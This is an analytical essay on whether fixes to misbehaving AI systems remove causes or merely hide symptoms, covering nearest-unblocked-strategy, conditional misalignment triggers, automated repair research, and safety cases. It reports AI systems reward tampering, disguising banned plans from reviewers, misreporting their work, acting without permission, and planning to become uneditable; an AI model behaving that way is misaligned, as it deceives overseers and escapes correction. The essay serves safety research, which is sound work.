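A repair can remove the cause of a fault by changing whatever produces the bad behaviour, or it can merely suppress a symptom by stopping the behaviour in the situations where people have seen it. A guard over the household robot's lens suppresses a symptom, because the robot still values a high score more than a clean room. Either kind of repair will pass the test that revealed the fault, so to tell them apart the engineer has to change the situation, for example by giving the robot access to its scoring program.

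Suppressing a symptom is sometimes enough. A guard that blocks one way of tampering works well on a robot that will never have another, and it is quick and easy to add. But an upgrade changes the robot's options, so a repair that leaves the cause in place is the kind most likely to fail as the robot becomes more capable.

Developers sometimes find the cause of a fault. After a long-running OpenAI model overstepped its limits, the company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained the model to remember them better, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. This kind of repair may well last, since a more capable model will probably have a better memory anyway, but it wouldn't help with a model that remembers a rule and still breaks it.

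The cause of a fault is harder to fix when the correction depends on catching the system misbehaving. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of penalising the lies that people detect, which may teach a system to avoid only detectable lies.

Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 lies in 10,000 answers, and a fact-checking program detects 800 of them. The developer penalises those lies in training until the program detects none. The chatbot may now be honest, but the program would also detect no lies if the chatbot still told the other 200, or if it had replaced the 800 with lies the program can't detect and still told 1,000.

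A second program not used in the training could help. If it detects half of the lies that the first one misses, it will find 0, 100 or 500 of them, depending on what the chatbot learned. But if the developer then uses the second program for training too, she will need a third program for this check.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky expects that if designers forbid one bad behaviour at a time, the system will keep moving to a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Then the programmers make it more intelligent, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice before it acts, and subtract 100 points from its score for any event in which it administers heroin. The table shows what happens as it becomes even more intelligent.

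| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Develop a new drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcibly giving people heroin |
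| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce their own opiates | Nothing, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI |

The programmers notice six bad plans in time, understand each one and correct it, which is almost everything that optimists expect of them. After the sixth correction, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

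Arbital also describes the pattern in symbols. In round i, the AI has a utility function U_i, and its best available plan is X_i. The programmers dislike X_i, so they add a penalty P_i that covers it:

U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i.

The AI then settles on an acceptable plan. When more options become available, its best plan is X_{i+1}, which is very similar to X_i but just outside what P_i covers.

Each penalty achieves little because the household robot can switch to another way of scoring highly without cleaning. Suppose it earns 10 points for honest cleaning, 100 for taping a photograph over its lens, and 99 for propping the photograph on a chair in front of the lens. If the engineer takes off 200 points for anything taped to the lens, the robot will use the chair. To make it clean the room, she has to penalise every available option that scores more than 10, and next year's robot will have options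 she hasn't thought of.

Arbital gives three conditions for this problem. The system must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that when one is blocked it looks for another. It must have too many options for anyone to list. And its designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is almost equivalent to it. Chess has too many positions to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching it. A program that is supposed to make people happy has too many options to check and no exact definition of its goal.

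Similarly, when a profitable practice becomes illegal, people often switch to one that barely complies with the letter of the law. But laws with loopholes can still prevent a lot of harm, so imperfect patches may be worth making as long as people can keep adding to them.

In the comments, a researcher whom the article's author calls Paul replies that sensible developers would never try to maximise an explicit goal and rule out bad solutions one at a time, because that approach looks "totally doomed". The author expects advanced systems to end up searching for the maximum of something anyway. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* takes the problem seriously but explores whether designers could find a semi-general patch. The approach preferred on Arbital is to build systems that choose only from approved kinds of plan.

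Evidence from language models partly supports Paul's view. They have no explicit goal that a programmer could add a penalty to, and training on a few thousand examples can change how they behave in many other situations. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on known faults teaches a model anything beyond avoiding those particular faults.

### Repairs that leave a trigger

The clearest evidence of incomplete repair comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies that other researchers had proposed.

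One remedy is to mix harmless examples into the training data, and another is to train the model on them afterwards. A third is *inoculation prompting*, which means adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. For example, a developer might tell the model that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks, so that learning to do it doesn't also teach the model to behave badly in general. The researchers also revisited an earlier dataset with a similar purpose, in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching.

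The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues added cues that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, for instance, they asked for the answer as Python code.

| Remedy | Model | Bad answers in standard test | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
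| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Almost 0% | 0.41% |
| Present the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Almost 0% | 7.1% |

A developer who ran only the standard test would have thought all four repairs had worked. The model trained on fish recipes also matched the original on a common test of truthfulness, so it showed no general damage.

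The repairs often eliminated bad behaviour when there was no cue and reduced it when there was one, and Dubiński and colleagues think they may still be useful. After later training on harmless conversations, only 0.41% of answers were bad, or roughly ten in 2,400, though models without any of this training gave none. At that rate, a tester would need more than 700 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and she would have to know which cue to use. The researchers knew the cue because they had chosen the bad data themselves.

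In one experiment with inoculation prompting, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, alongside an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, nine of the ten resulting models almost never identified themselves as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in a substantial share of answers, which suggests that the models were responding to familiar words rather than to the instruction's meaning.

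The remedy worked better for GPT-4.1 when the model trained on answers it had written itself, as models usually do in reinforcement learning. It gave bad answers 11.6% of the time when given the exact training instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Instructions that were similar, or that said the opposite, no longer triggered bad answers. But training on its own answers didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B.

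Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the same problem in 2025 in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for real products. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team found a model could still misbehave in some contexts after further training on human preferences, and that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the misalignment. This suggests that such faults aren't confined to artificial experiments, and that the choice of remedy matters. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an earlier experiment on reward tampering, retraining also reduced the fault without eliminating it.

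Dubiński and colleagues didn't directly test whether a repair lasts, because they didn't repair a model and then make it more capable. The teaching dataset gives a small hint. With a cue, it led to bad answers 0.3% of the time in GPT-4o and 7.1% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a developer who concluded from GPT-4o that the data was almost harmless would have been wrong about GPT-4.1.

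### Automated repair of ten known faults

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for ways to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, got the model's scores on three to five safety tests, and tried again.

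For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They combined these fractions using the geometric mean. A method that achieved 90%, 90% and 10% of the possible improvement on three tests would score 43% (the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 63% for an ordinary average. This favours repairs that work on every test over repairs that work on only some.

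The best methods achieved 82% of the possible improvement for deception, with results for other behaviours ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Each of the ten faults had a further safety test that the agents never saw, and the leading method improved the score on all ten of these tests. The repaired models also behaved better in almost all of the longer conversations that another AI designed to provoke the fault. When agents worked towards only one test, though, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Agents seem to find more general fixes when they work towards several different tests, because hiding a symptom can be enough to improve the score on a single one.

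Chen and colleagues found that the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, they applied each method afresh to the larger model, rather than repairing a small model and then making it more capable. Their result is enough if designers can repair every new model before it does any harm, but it doesn't show whether a repaired model will stay repaired as it learns.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data to repair a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, with its full safety training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the score used for this comparison, which may have inflated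 its result. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the same index.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is probably the most important missing test, because developers use such training to make models more capable. Good tests also already existed for all ten faults. The researchers warn that a fault may be too minor in weak models for anyone to build a test for it, and may then become dangerous in a stronger model.

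The agents also cheated sometimes, and Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a second automated system that also reduced failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one technique for getting round a model's safeguards. So repairing a known, measurable fault is becoming fairly easy, and developers could repeat the work for every new model.

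Designers may have to fix the same fault again in a later version. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more willing to act without permission. OpenAI had worked on the second problem in its long-running model only months earlier. The company caught the decline in internal tests, but the good behaviour of one version hadn't carried over to the next.

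### Whether early repairs make the final failure worse

A repair that holds for a while might even be harmful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They think that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

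1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which plausible steps lead to the implausible conclusion that we shouldn't take AI safety measures, and they ask which step their opponents would reject. By a failure, they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a robot with a photograph over its lens doesn't count. But fixing many small faults could keep a company building stronger systems until one of them does fail on that scale. The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

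The first is the obvious candidate. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes much finer control than doing damage does. They add that even if AI helps defenders as much as it increases the danger, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make a failure certain.

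The best reply is that designers learn from repairs. When Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training, for example, it identified the tasks that had given the model bad habits and changed those tasks. Cappelen and colleagues consider a related view, that people learn more from a more serious first failure. Using a climbing analogy, they answer that if giving a climber chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They also answer that organisations may be too slow to apply what they learn. The second answer is stronger, because the first assumes that nothing learned on one climb makes the next one safer, which is the point in dispute.

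Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm and a late one would do 100. If nobody repairs the early fault, the early failure happens, but there is a chance s that the shock leads people to prevent the late one. The expected harm is

1 + 100(1 − s).

If somebody does repair the fault, there is a chance t that people learn enough from the repair, or in the time it gives them, to prevent the late failure. The expected harm is then

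100(1 − t).

The repair makes things worse only if s is more than 0.01 larger than t. If people learn nothing either way, repairing is slightly better because it avoids the early harm. The argument therefore depends on whether people learn more from a disaster than from a repair. A patch that hides a symptom teaches designers very little and may leave them overconfident, so the argument applies much better to it than to a repair that identifies the cause.

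Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures reduce both the chance of a fall and the damage it would do. Their example is handles fixed to the rock, which make climbing easier and give the climber something to grab as she falls.

### How much time a warning leaves

Carlsmith's argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity leaves some room for correction. One of its six premises is that AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and another is that this power-seeking grows until people permanently lose control. People could still act after the damage and before they lose control, but Carlsmith points out that a warning helps little if much more capable systems follow soon after.

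OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Before the Hugging Face break-in, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' behaviour and the end of the tests. At that pace, OpenAI could have a successor ready before it finished dealing with a fault in the current model.

Automated repair could help, but mainly with faults that appear quickly. An agent can do 150 half-hour training runs one after another in about three days. If a fault appears only after a system has worked on its own for three days, 150 consecutive trials would take well over a year. Developers can run trials in parallel, but Chen and colleagues still worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

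Financial pressure also encourages developers to patch a fault instead of finding its cause. Arbital warns that developers have a short-term incentive to make today's system show no visible problems, and a patch does that. If a patch takes a week and finding the cause takes three months, the product still looks the same to customers either way. A manager who chooses the patch may sincerely believe that it is enough, especially if the system then passes its tests.

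Commercial pressure can also favour safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers dislike a model that misleads them about its work, but they have much less reason to reject one whose fault hasn't yet affected them.

How long a company will wait also depends on its competitors. Zvi suggested that Anthropic could hold back its most capable new models until the end of the year because it was ahead, but would be free to release them sooner if OpenAI upgraded its own models or another company caught up.

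### What a safety case has to show

One way to resist this pressure is to make developers justify going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. The developer has to explain why the tests support the conclusion, so a list of passed tests isn't enough.

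In a safety case for the repaired household robot, the engineer would have to explain what caused the tampering and why her repair removes that cause. She would need results from tests that she hadn't used to develop the repair. She would also have to say what would limit the damage if she were wrong. Because a safety case applies only "in a given context", if the company wanted to give the robot stronger arms or a new job, she would have to explain why the old results still applied.

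On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal applies safety cases to training as well as release, which makes sense after a year in which several models did harm before their release. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

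In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run while it used smaller-scale training to gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The delay gave it time to find problems, but in a safety case based on those smaller runs, OpenAI would still have to explain why a fault absent from them wouldn't appear in the large one.

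By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) admits that these requirements slow its releases. It also says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on containment. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment.

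In a safety case of this kind, developers can argue that if the fault came back, monitors would catch it and barriers would limit the harm. They don't have to prove that the repair removed the cause. Engineers can test a barrier more directly than a model's motives, but they have to test it again for each more capable model. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

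Somebody also has to be able to reject the case. OpenAI decides whether its own protections are sufficient, though its internal safety advisers may review those decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. An engineer who had spent three months on a repair would probably find her argument convincing, so a reviewer with nothing to gain from the next release would judge it better.
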